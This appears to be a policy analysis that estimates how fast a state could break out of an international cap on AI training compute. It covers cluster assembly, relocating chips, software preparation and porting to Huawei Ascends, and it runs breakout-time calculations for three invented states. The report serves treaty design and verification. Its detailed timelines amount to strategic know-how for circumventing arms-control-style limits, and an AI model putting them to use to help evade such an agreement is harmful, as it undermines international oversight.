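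The forecasts for Colossus 2 were too optimistic even though xAI had bought a warehouse and had experience from Colossus 1. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a gigawatt was possible within nine months of the purchase, or by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Musk said the site had reached a gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling.

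Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports a site far larger than any Chinese site in the first table. At VNET's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt of computing equipment would amount to about 560,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as Colossus 2 runs on slightly less power. But the five largest data centers on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026 are all American, and the smallest is 636 MW, so the Z.ai site may still be far from full.

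A state does not need to wait for a gigawatt of capacity to match today's frontier. The first cluster at Colossus 2, with 278,000 H100-equivalents, was running after 233 days. At 35 percent utilization, it could have reached 5e26 FLOP in another 60 days. A run ten times larger, at 5e27 FLOP, would have finished on day 828 on that cluster alone. If the run had instead started on day 472, when 1.1 million H100-equivalents were available, it would have finished on day 621.

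### Retasking chips where they are

The quickest option is to leave the chips in place and switch them to training. Engineers stop the existing jobs, save or delete the users' data, install the training software and check that the network can handle a single large job. A cluster that has trained large models before needs little else. One that has only served users may lack fast connections between its servers, and adding them is a separate construction project.

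On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using them by June 1, based on the announcement rather than observation. Anthropic and the site's owner had presumably prepared beforehand. They were also cooperating, which the owner of a seized site might refuse to do.

The United States might only need to retask an existing site. Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November 2026, and at 35 percent utilization it would reach the lower target in 11 days. The largest of the three Chinese sites, VNET's, would need 134 days. China has just under two million H100-equivalents, so most of its chips must be at other sites, and it would gain more than the United States from linking or moving them.

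Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to work together across regions, and those in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Neither the article nor the construction dates show how long it took to connect them. Where spare fiber already runs between two sites, installing equipment at the ends might take one to three months. Digging a new route across hundreds of miles would take longer, even for a government that could override landowners. The three Chinese sites together hold 236,000 H100-equivalents. Linked at 90 percent pooling efficiency, they would reach the lower target in 78 days, so they would finish sooner than VNET's site working alone if the link took less than 56 days to set up.

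### Moving chips to one site

Relocation takes six steps:

1. Prepare the destination, with floors, power, cooling and network cables ready for the chips that are coming.
2. Record how the servers are configured and connected, and copy any data worth keeping.
3. Shut down the servers, drain the liquid cooling if they have it, disconnect them and pack them.
4. Transport them under guard.
5. Mount them and reconnect power, cooling and network.
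6. Test them, first one by one and then together.

No company is known to have moved a frontier-scale cluster, so an estimate has to rely on the installation rates. Transport is unlikely to be the slowest step. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 servers, and assuming a truck carries 50 servers, the move would take 250 truckloads. Twenty trucks making one trip a day would finish in 13 days, though some chips would arrive damaged. Reconnecting the chips would take 19 days at the record rate reported for Colossus and about six months at the rate for Abilene's first building.

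Preparing the destination can take several months, but the chips can keep running at their old sites until the first hall is ready, then move in batches. If packing, transport and reinstallation overlap, 100,000 chips might be out of use for one to two months.

Whether moving the chips saves time depends mainly on where they start. If 300,000 H100-equivalents are already at a few large sites, a move would shorten the run for the lower target by only about six days, and any relocation would delay the start by more than that. If the same chips are spread over about 100 small sites, moving them saves time as long as it delays the start by less than 102 days. The state would have to beat xAI's 122 days with three times as many chips, although several crews could work in parallel. For the higher target, moving them would shorten the run by more than 1,000 days, enough to justify waiting even for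 a new building.

### Testing a new cluster

A building can look finished months before its chips are ready. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the site's first building looked complete on January 28, 2026, and began operating 78 days later, on April 16. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between finishing a roof and first operation for interior work, rack installation and network integration. For VNET's buildings, it allows three months from structural completion.

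Those periods include both installation and testing, which companies rarely report separately. Engineers usually run each server at full load first, because many faulty parts fail early. They then check the network links, train a small model on groups of servers to compare the result with a known one, and enlarge the job step by step. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, two to eight weeks of testing seems reasonable.

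A state in a hurry could start the real run before it finished testing. If an untested cluster spent 75 percent of its time on useful training, as Reflection's did, and a tested one 92 percent, a month of training on the untested cluster would produce five to six days' less progress than a month on the tested one, but spending that month on testing would lose all 30 days. Even at 44 percent, the worst case among the published runs, starting early would give the state about two weeks of progress. However, some faults produce wrong numbers instead of stopping the run, which can spoil the model without anyone noticing. The best compromise is probably to test every server for a day or two before the start, and the rest of the system during the run.

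### What money and emergency powers can shorten

Governments can cut permitting delays almost immediately. When xAI needed power for Colossus 2, it put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. A national government could grant such exemptions nationwide. It could also overrule local bans, such as the one on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists among the obstacles to OpenAI's plans.

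Spending more mostly shortens construction. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene, and the first buildings still took 12 months from the start of vertical construction. That was the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured.

Cheaper structures can save more time than extra workers. At Prometheus, Meta put some of its chips in tents made of aluminum frames and weatherproof fabric. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the tents as trading reliability for speed, with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators. This trade suits a training run, which can tolerate interruptions.

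The tents also show that power equipment can delay a data center after the building is up. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates land clearing for one group of tents to June 2025, and one had its roof by mid-October, four and a half months later. In August 2026 the turbines meant to power it were still not running. Epoch AI expected them to be running at the end of November, more than 13 months after the roof went up. A government that used tents would have to requisition power equipment to benefit from their speed.

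Changing the equipment at a running site also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's working capacity fell by a quarter for about seven weeks in the fall of 2025, while xAI replaced chillers with cooling towers. A state that swaps its H100s for stored GB300s should expect a similar interruption.

More crews speed up installation until trained technicians run out. Testing is the hardest stage to speed up, because engineers have to find one fault before they can see the next, though spare servers help them replace bad ones quickly.

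The assembly times below are judgments. They run from the decision to break out until a training run can start, with some testing still to do. They assume that the state has the chips and can requisition power equipment. The values for installation and relocation assume about 100,000 chips per site and a separate crew at each site.

| Route | Low (days) | Middle (days) | High (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
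| Retask a large cluster in place | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Link 2 to 8 large sites | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Install stored chips in an existing building | 120 | 230 | 365 |
| Move chips from small sites into an existing building | 130 | 260 | 400 |
| Install chips in a new building | 365 | 490 | 900 |

The low value for an existing building comes from Colossus 1 and the middle value from Colossus 2. For a new building, the middle value matches Abilene and New Carlisle, and the high value is close to the 30 months in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. A government could probably take less time than the high value, since Microsoft had no emergency powers and may not have been in a hurry when clearing began in 2023. The values for linking sites have the least evidence.

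## Preparing data, software and staff for the run

While crews install and connect the chips, researchers and engineers have to prepare the training data and software and design the model. A state without an experienced team could finish its cluster a year or more before this work is good enough to justify starting the run.

### The order of the work

A developer normally goes through six steps:

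1. Collect text and other data, and filter out duplicates, spam and low-quality pages.
2. Write the training code, which divides the model among the chips, saves checkpoints and restarts after failures.
3. Train many small models to choose the size of the large one, its mix of data and its settings.
4. Do trial runs with larger models to find faults.
5. Pretrain the model.
6. Post-train it, largely in practice environments. An environment is a set of tasks, such as repairing a program, along with software that scores the model's attempts.

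| Step | Possible during assembly | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All of it | |
| Training code | Most of it, on a few hundred chips of the right type | Tuning for the full cluster |
| Small experiments | All of them, even at scattered sites | |
| Trial runs | Runs that fit on the largest working site | Runs on the full cluster |
| Pretraining | | All of it |
| Post-training | Building environments and testing them on an older model | The training itself |

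The team can keep building environments during pretraining only if pretraining lasts long enough. With a million H100-equivalents, the whole run for the lower target of 5e26 FLOP takes 17 days, so the environments would have to be almost ready when it starts.

A state could do much of this work before it breaks out. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by training small models with 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP each and extrapolating to a final run of 3.8e25 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 1e22 FLOP unrestricted, so its compute limits would allow experiments of the same size. Extrapolating from them would be less reliable than it was for Meta, though, because the lower target is 50,000 times the largest experiment, compared with 3,800 times for Meta's final run.

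A frontier run also needs more text than many developers have ready. Pretraining a model with a trillion active parameters on 5e26 FLOP takes 83 trillion tokens, or 42 trillion if half the compute goes to reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, several of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens. A team can repeat good text or generate more with an existing model, and chips at scattered sites can run that model while the cluster is being assembled.

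Some faults in the data show up only after training starts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early jumps in the loss to passages that repeated a single token throughout. It also reports that the loss dipped 16 times in each phase of training, which revealed duplicates that had been missed.

Small trial runs don't reveal every problem either. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with up to 36 billion parameters, had to go back to an earlier checkpoint at most 1.2 times per 100,000 updates. The flagship, with 375 billion, was not among these stable runs, but neither was a model with 7 billion, so size wasn't the only cause. Jumps in the loss also occurred late in training, and the size of the gradient gave little warning of them.

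### OpenAI's year of preparation for GPT-4.5

The most detailed public account of preparing a frontier run is an OpenAI podcast about GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the podcast, quotes a team member as saying that work began about a year before the run. The researchers designing the model and the engineers designing the computer system began working closely together six to nine months before the run. Epoch AI thinks the run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and lasted from May to September 2024, so preparation would have started around May 2023.

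The team spent part of that year testing whether each improvement still helped as models got larger. It also did "a number of very large de-risking runs," as quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to change how the software tracked the model's state across several clusters.

Even so, the run started with known problems. At its initial speed, training would have taken around two years, according to the team's status page. The engineers fixed faults while the run continued, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 90 to 165 days. One fault crashed the run once every hundred to a thousand updates. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the real one, a simple summation function in the widely used PyTorch software.

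A state could start early and fix problems during the run, but only if its engineers can find them. An inexperienced team might also stop the run too often over false alarms. When something in the GPT-4.5 run looked seriously wrong, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

A year of preparation is probably too long for a state that only wants to match an existing model. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI was aiming for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and was also waiting for a new cluster. According to the podcast notes, experience and better systems have since made it much easier to train a model like GPT-4 again. GPT-4.5 is a better guide to the higher target of 5e27 FLOP, because that run would also be well beyond what the developer had trained before.

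### Compute used outside the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The $5 billion figure is based on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter, and on the assumption that OpenAI spread its reported research costs over two years.

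The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Published figures for a single model can leave out this spending. For example, DeepSeek's report on V3 gives a total of 2.79 million GPU-hours, which excludes earlier research and experiments.

OpenAI's ratio probably overstates how much other work a breakout would require, because a state that wants one model doesn't need OpenAI's whole research program. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments made up a smaller share of OpenAI's calculations than of its spending. Applied directly, the ratio would add 1,550 days of other work on the same chips to a 165-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

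A state that is catching up can also copy decisions that others have already tested. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But the evidence is weak. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be about 12 percent without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

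For a state trying to match the frontier, it seems reasonable to allow about 30 percent of the final run's compute for experiments, with a range of 10 to 100 percent, though these figures are judgments. If 100,000 H100-equivalents work on experiments at 20 percent utilization during a 90-day assembly period, they perform 1.6e26 FLOP, or 31 percent of the lower target. The experiments would add nothing to breakout time because they would run during assembly. If the state instead ran them after assembly on its only cluster, at the utilization of the final run, they would add 50 days.

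With a million chips, the same experiments would take only five days of computing, but the work would still take much longer because researchers have to study one set of results before designing the next. A state that plans only for the final run will therefore underestimate the chips it needs if it has few, and the researchers' time it needs if it has many. Such a plan also leaves no time for a failed attempt. A team that abandons a 165-day run halfway and starts again finishes after 248 days.

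### Moving from Nvidia chips to Ascends

A state may have to train on chips that its developers haven't used before. For China, this would mostly mean moving from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascends, which requires changes at several levels:

- The kernels, small programs that carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication, have to run on Huawei's CANN platform instead of Nvidia's CUDA.
- The communication software has to suit Huawei's connections between chips.
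- The training code has to divide the model differently, because each chip has a different balance of calculating speed, memory and bandwidth.
- Engineers have to check that the new code produces the same numbers as the old, since small errors can build up over a long run.

Sometimes a developer has to change the model's design to suit its chips. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs before choosing the one in *Pangu Ultra MoE*. Huawei's Ascend chips multiply numbers in blocks of 16 by 16, so the engineers chose dimensions divisible by 16. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 percent faster than one with 66, although it had only 8 percent fewer layers. A developer that changes its design may have to repeat some of its small experiments.

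DeepSeek had trouble with this change in 2025. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch to Ascends after it released its R1 model in January. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for the next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the finished model. The same article says the problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May release.

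These accounts rest on one Financial Times report, which cites three unnamed people. The exact faults DeepSeek encountered aren't public. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions general complaints about Ascend chips, including instability, slow connections between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's.

Huawei had already trained large models on its Ascend chips by then. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of the chips, which implies about 1.1e25 FLOP. Part of the difference may be that Huawei designed its models for its own hardware, while DeepSeek had probably designed R2 for Nvidia's. This suggests that sending in the chip maker's engineers doesn't solve the problem quickly.

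Other developers were slow to follow. In mid-June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. Two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said it had trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

Meituan didn't name the chip maker, but *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) mentions Huawei's communication library, which suggests the chips were Huawei Ascends. According to the article, Meituan's team wrote new kernels that give exactly the same result every time from the same input, which makes faulty chips easier to find. Automatic recovery and other changes cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent.

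If Meituan's account is right, LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence that a company other than Huawei can train a large model on Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that the account was hard to verify at the time. The run was also far from frontier scale. The model uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token, and sources put the training data at more than 30 or 35 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 1e25 FLOP, or 2 percent of the lower target of 5e26 FLOP. The cluster processed slightly over a trillion tokens a day, and at that pace it would need more than four years to reach the target.

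Other successes reported in 2026 are smaller still. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, reports that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to train a model with only 17 billion parameters active for each token. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes only post-training, on about 1,000 Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a post-training test on a smaller DeepSeek model. The test ran on 128 chips for 800 updates without a fault, but it processed at most 0.8 billion tokens, so it shows little about whether a cluster can stay stable for months.

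In a breakout, China might not need to train on Ascends. In ChinaTalk's count, Nvidia and other imported chips make up about half of the H100-equivalents on Chinese soil. If the earlier deductions apply equally to both halves, China has about 266,000 usable H100-equivalents of imported chips, out of 530,000 in total. At 35 percent utilization, the imported chips alone would reach the lower target in 62 days, compared with 31 for the whole stock. The state could pretrain on the imported chips alone and use the Ascends for experiments and text generation. For the higher target, including the Ascends would save around 310 days, which would justify spending several months porting the training software to them.

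### Open models, published methods and AI coding systems

A team starting in late 2026 has much more to work with than OpenAI had in 2023. Strong open-weight models can filter text, write training data and serve as a starting point for further training. Developers have also published many of their methods. In September 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei released kernels and communication software for Ascends, described in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. The matrix library has the same programming interface as DeepSeek's existing one, so developers can move to Ascends without rewriting all the code that uses it. But DeepSeek and Huawei built and tested the libraries on the newer Ascend 950, while most of the Ascends in the estimates for China are 910Bs and 910Cs.

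Published methods don't replace experience. Huawei released its two Pangu reports in April and May 2025, but DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, had still not trained R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips by August. Reports tend to describe the settings that worked and leave out most of those that failed. The K2-Horizon team had a large literature to draw on and still had to deal with jumps in the loss.

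AI coding systems help most when a quick test shows whether the code is right, as when engineers port a kernel and can compare its output with the Nvidia version's. A crash that occurs once in a thousand updates on a full cluster takes much longer to investigate, because testing each possible fix takes hours of training. Greenblatt estimates that AI assistance sped up overall progress by 15 to 20 percent in 2026. With that speedup, 150 days of preparation would take between 125 and 130. Engineering alone may speed up more.

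A state that broke out would probably lose access to foreign coding systems, but the loss might not hurt China much. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the Chinese model LongCat-2.0 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Preparation times for three starting positions

The preparation times below are judgments. They cover the period from the decision to break out until the main run can start, and assume the state made no special preparations beforehand. They take into account the open models, published methods and coding systems available in late 2026.

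| Starting position | Target (FLOP) | Low (days) | Middle (days) | High (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active developer at the frontier | 5e26 | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| Active developer at the frontier | 5e27 | 60 | 180 | 365 |
| Developer about a year behind | 5e26 | 60 | 150 | 270 |
| Chips but no such team | 5e26 | 270 | 540 | 900 |
| Added for an unfamiliar type of chip | Either | 30 | 90 | 240 |

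An active frontier developer already has data, code and environments, and may be about to start its next run. For the lower target, it mainly has to adapt its software to the sites the government gives it and do trial runs. The values for the higher target are based on the preparation for GPT-4.5. The high value is the full year of preparation, and the middle value is six months, the low end of the six to nine months that researchers and engineers spent working closely together.

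These values are for a developer that has trained a large model recently. After several years under a cap, a developer's code would be out of date and some of its staff would have left, so the values for a developer a year behind would be more realistic.

LongCat is the closest precedent for a developer in that position. Meituan released its first LongCat model in late 2025 and LongCat-2.0 at the end of June 2026. Pretraining took at least a month at a trillion tokens a day, which leaves up to about six months for preparation, although the team may have started before the first model came out. A frontier run is about 50 times larger and would need more trial runs. But Meituan's preparation included the work of training on Chinese chips, which the table counts separately.

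LongCat also supports the long estimate for a state with no team. Meituan formed its team in 2023 and took about two years to release a first model. A government in an emergency could spend more and recruit more aggressively, so the middle value is 18 months. It could save the most time by hiring a few dozen people who have trained large models elsewhere, which might bring its preparation time close to that of a developer a year behind.

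The allowance for unfamiliar chips is based on DeepSeek's attempt to train on such chips, which had not succeeded within about seven months of R1's release. The middle value is shorter than seven months because developers now have Huawei's and DeepSeek's software and several working examples. The estimator should add the full allowance only if all other preparation has to wait for porting, since other staff can collect data and build environments at the same time. A developer that has already trained large models on its chips needs no allowance.

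## Combining the steps into a breakout time

Assembly and preparation overlap, so an estimator shouldn't add them together. The main run starts when both are finished, and the slower of the two sets the date:

breakout time = longer of (assembly time, preparation time) + run time + post-training time

If assembling the cluster takes 120 days and preparation takes 180, and both begin on the same day, the training run starts on day 180. Assembling the cluster a month faster would not make the run start sooner.

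The overlap isn't perfect, since trial runs on the full cluster may add another week or two after a slow assembly. The two kinds of work can also compete for the same engineers. The examples below ignore both delays.

The compute targets already include the FLOP used in post-training, so the post-training term covers only the extra days that more chips wouldn't save, such as those spent comparing settings, repeating a stage that went wrong and choosing between versions of the model.

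*Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long these steps took for an openly published language model. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training another nine, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. For one stage, a full comparison needed only 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to faults. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days to produce an improved version.

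A frontier model is much larger and needs more kinds of practice, so the examples below allow 30 days, which is a judgment call. Release dates are a poor guide to this period because, as Epoch AI notes, developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends.

### Two states with chips already running

The three states in this section are invented, and all train at 35 percent utilization. A chip-day is one day of work by one H100-equivalent. At that utilization, 5e26 FLOP takes 16.5 million chip-days and 5e27 FLOP takes 165 million.

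State A has 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site with enough power. Training takes 165 days for the lower target of 5e26 FLOP and 1,653 days for the higher target of 5e27. Its developer is already at the frontier, so the middle values from the earlier tables apply. Preparation takes 45 days for the lower target and 180 for the higher one. Retasking the cluster takes only 30 days and happens during preparation, so it adds no time. Adding preparation, training and 30 days of post-training gives a breakout time of 240 days for the lower target and 1,863 days, or just over five years, for the higher one.

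State B has a million H100-equivalents at 20 sites. Linking the sites reduces the chips' useful work by 20 percent, so they train as fast as 800,000 would at one site. The run takes 21 days for the lower target and 207 days for the higher one. State B also has a frontier developer, but linking 20 sites should take longer than the 90 days assumed for two to eight sites, so the example uses 120 days.

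For the lower target, State B has to wait for its network and finishes on day 171. For the higher target, it has to wait for its researchers and finishes on day 417. Adding all the parts together would have given 537 days.

State B has ten times as many chips as State A but reaches the lower target only 69 days sooner, because work before and after the main run takes 150 of its 171 days. If State B could link half its sites by day 60 and trained only on those, the run would take 41 days instead of 21, but the state would finish sooner, on day 131.

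### How many stored chips to install

State C has a large stock of chips in warehouses and installs 820 a day, the average rate reported for the first half of Colossus 1. It has to decide how many to install before it starts training. A larger cluster trains faster but takes longer to build. If N is the number of chips, r the number installed each day and W the chip-days the target requires, the run finishes after:

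N ÷ r + W ÷ N

The table shows the result for the lower target, leaving out preparation and post-training for now.

| Chips installed before the start | Building (days) | Training (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 61 | 331 | 392 |
| 100,000 | 122 | 165 | 287 |
| 116,000 | 142 | 142 | 284 |
| 200,000 | 244 | 83 | 327 |
| 300,000 | 366 | 55 | 421 |

The best size is the one at which another day of installation saves exactly one day of training. With 116,000 chips in place, another 820 would add 0.7 percent to the cluster, and 0.7 percent of a 142-day run is one day. In general:

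best N = √(W × r) = √(16.5 million × 820) ≈ 116,000

At this size, building and training always take equally long. The state doesn't have to match this size exactly, since stopping at 100,000 chips adds only three days to the breakout time, but waiting for 300,000 adds more than four months.

For the higher target, the best cluster has about 368,000 chips. Building it takes 449 days and training the model takes another 449, for a total of 898 days. A target ten times larger takes only about three times as long, because the longer run makes it worth building a bigger cluster.

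### Adding chips during the run

State C would finish sooner if each chip started training as soon as it was installed. After t days it has r × t chips, and on average they have been working for half that time, so together they have done r × t² ÷ 2 chip-days of work. Setting that equal to W gives:

t = √(2W ÷ r) = √(33 million ÷ 820) ≈ 201 days

That is 83 days sooner than waiting for the best cluster. By the end, the state has installed about 165,000 chips. For the higher target, the same method takes 635 days instead of 898.

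Developers do enlarge clusters during a run. The Olmo 3 team pretrained on 512 GPUs for about nine and a half days and then on 1,024 for another 35. If the other 512 GPUs weren't available earlier, starting without them saved almost five days compared with waiting for them. Epoch AI also believes developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run, with some engineering effort.

A state couldn't add chips one at a time, though, because engineers have to stop the run, divide the model differently and test the new machines whenever the cluster grows. Suppose State C adds its chips in halls of 25,000, as xAI did in Memphis. At one hall every 30 days, it would finish on day 216 instead of day 201. If the run stopped for two days each time a hall joined, it would finish on about day 224.

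The larger problem is that the first chips don't arrive on day one. The 820 a day is an average over 122 days, and xAI reportedly spent only the last 19 installing chips. If State C followed the same schedule and its building held 100,000 chips, no chips would run for the first 103 days. Starting the training run during installation would then save only nine or ten days, and the run would end on day 278. A state with several buildings that become ready at different times would come closer to the 201 days.

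The actual breakout time falls between 201 and 284 days, because a state has little reason to leave working chips idle until the last one is installed but can't use all of them from the start.

Preparation time narrows the gap further. State C's developer is about a year behind the frontier, so it needs 150 days to prepare for the lower target. If the state waits until its cluster is finished to start training, it can keep installing chips until day 150 without delaying the run. It then has 123,000 chips and trains for 134 days, so the run still ends on day 284.

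If chips join as they arrive, those installed before preparation ends can't begin the main run, but they are all ready when it starts. With P for the preparation time, the finish becomes:

t = √(P² + 2W ÷ r)

With 150 days of preparation, the run ends on day 251. The 150-day delay pushes back the end of the run by only 50 days because the state starts training with a cluster of 123,000 chips. Letting chips join as they arrive then saves only about 34 days compared with waiting for the finished cluster, down from 83 days without the delay.

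### Breakout times for the three states

Each case in the table includes 30 days of post-training. For the higher target, State C's developer is assumed to need 300 days to prepare, compared with 180 for a developer at the frontier.

| State | Target (FLOP) | Run starts on day | Run time (days) | Breakout time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one site | 5e26 | 45 | 165 | 240 |
| A: one site | 5e27 | 180 | 1,653 | 1,863 |
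| B: 20 linked sites | 5e26 | 120 | 21 | 171 |
| B: 20 linked sites | 5e27 | 180 | 207 | 417 |
| C: waits for the finished cluster | 5e26 | 150 | 134 | 314 |
| C: waits for the finished cluster | 5e27 | 449 | 449 | 928 |
| C: adds chips as they arrive | 5e26 | 150 | 101 | 281 |
| C: adds chips as they arrive | 5e27 | 300 | 402 | 732 |

State C starts with no working chips and a weaker developer, yet it reaches the higher target years before State A because it eventually has 370,000 to 580,000 chips running, while State A's cluster never grows. An estimate that counted only installed chips would miss this. The result depends on the large assumption that State C has that many chips in storage and enough electricity to run them.

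State A's breakout time for the higher target is the least realistic figure in the table. Nobody has trained one frontier model for four and a half years, and under normal conditions it would make no sense to try.

### Why developers keep runs short

A developer that starts a long training run commits to the methods available on the first day. If methods and chips are improving quickly, a rival can start later, train for a shorter time and still produce a better model.

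Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turn this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computing it can buy for a dollar grows exponentially at rate g. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T yields an amount of computing proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

If the end date is fixed, starting a training run later gives it more effective computing power but less time. The product of the two is largest when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years, where g is the yearly rate at which that power grows. Hardware alone improved at a rate of about 0.28 a year, which gives a best run length of 3.6 years. Including better methods shortens this to 1.2 years, and also including the growth of budgets shortens it to six and a half months.

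If the developer can spend new money on more chips during the run, it doesn't have to wait for that money before starting, so growing budgets matter less. Better methods can still justify waiting, because the developer largely fixes its approach at the start. With budgets growing, methods improving and chips being added during the run, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the longest sensible run is about ten months.

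Epoch AI later updated the estimate with newer data. It assumes that each year methods become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The combined rate of progress is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Progress in methods affects this result the most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of that progress, from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. These would put the limit between seven and nine months.

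Training runs have been approaching this length. Epoch AI finds that training time grew by about 40 percent a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. At that pace, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, though it could do so anytime between August 2025 and September 2029. Fithian's figure of four to six months for GPT-6 Astra is still below the limit.

Developers don't necessarily choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs are consistent with all but the shortest of the 2022 limits, but that the data don't support the underlying account of how developers decide. Runs may have stayed short for simpler reasons. Companies want to release products, hardware breaks, and a fault discovered late can force a team to throw away months of work. A developer that rents its chips can also wait and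 use far more of them for a short time. The limit is therefore more useful as a maximum run length than as a prediction of how long a run will last.

### Longer runs when progress stops

The 2022 formula maximizes the computing done by a deadline, while a state in a dash wants to finish a fixed amount of work as soon as possible, but the answer is the same. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when it pays to delay a long calculation and buy a faster computer later. Computing power at a given price was then doubling every 18 months, which gave a threshold of 18 ÷ ln 2, or 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months finishes earliest if it starts at once. For a longer one, it is better to wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months.

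With today's limit of 8.6 months, State A should start immediately on the lower target, which would take about five and a half months. The higher target would take 54 months if it started now. If it could keep up with commercial progress and replace its chips, it would do better to wait 16 months and then train for 8.6, finishing after about 24 months.

An agreement that froze progress would remove the state's reason to wait. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, possibly for decades. The table applies the same formula to slower rates of progress.

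| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly improvement in hardware | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.35-fold | 8.6 months |
| 3-fold | None | 11 months |
| 1.5-fold | None | 2.5 years |
| 1.1-fold | None | 10 years |
| None | None | No limit |

Freezing only the hardware makes little difference. State A's run of four and a half years would make sense only if methods and hardware together improved by less than about 25 percent a year. State A would also have to replace broken chips. If 5 percent failed each year and it had no spares, the run would take about 1,880 days instead of 1,653.

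A cap on training may not stop the supply of chips. In Gan's model of a pause, compute keeps doubling every six months. A state that couldn't enlarge its cluster during a run would have reason to delay any run that would take longer than about 8.7 months, even if training methods had stopped improving. This reason to wait would disappear if the state could add chips as they arrived.

The other parties also affect how long a frontier stays frozen. Gan assumes that a government that discovers a secret breach in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. Once rivals resumed training and research, a run planned for four and a half years would probably be out of date long before it ended.

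State A could instead choose a target it can reach sooner. In 8.6 months, its site can do about 7.9e26 FLOP, which is more than the lower target but less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

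## How far the answer moves when the assumptions change

An outsider would know few of the inputs for the three invented states exactly. The table changes the inputs one at a time to show which matter most for the lower target of 5e26 FLOP. State A has 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, and State B has a million at 20 linked sites. State C installs 820 stored chips a day, trains on them as they arrive, and is assumed to have 600,000 in storage. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence for each step.

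| Input | Range | State A (days) | State B (days) | State C (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | | 240 | 171 | 281 |
| Target compute | 1.7e26 to 1.5e27 FLOP | 130–571 | 157–212 | 220–409 |
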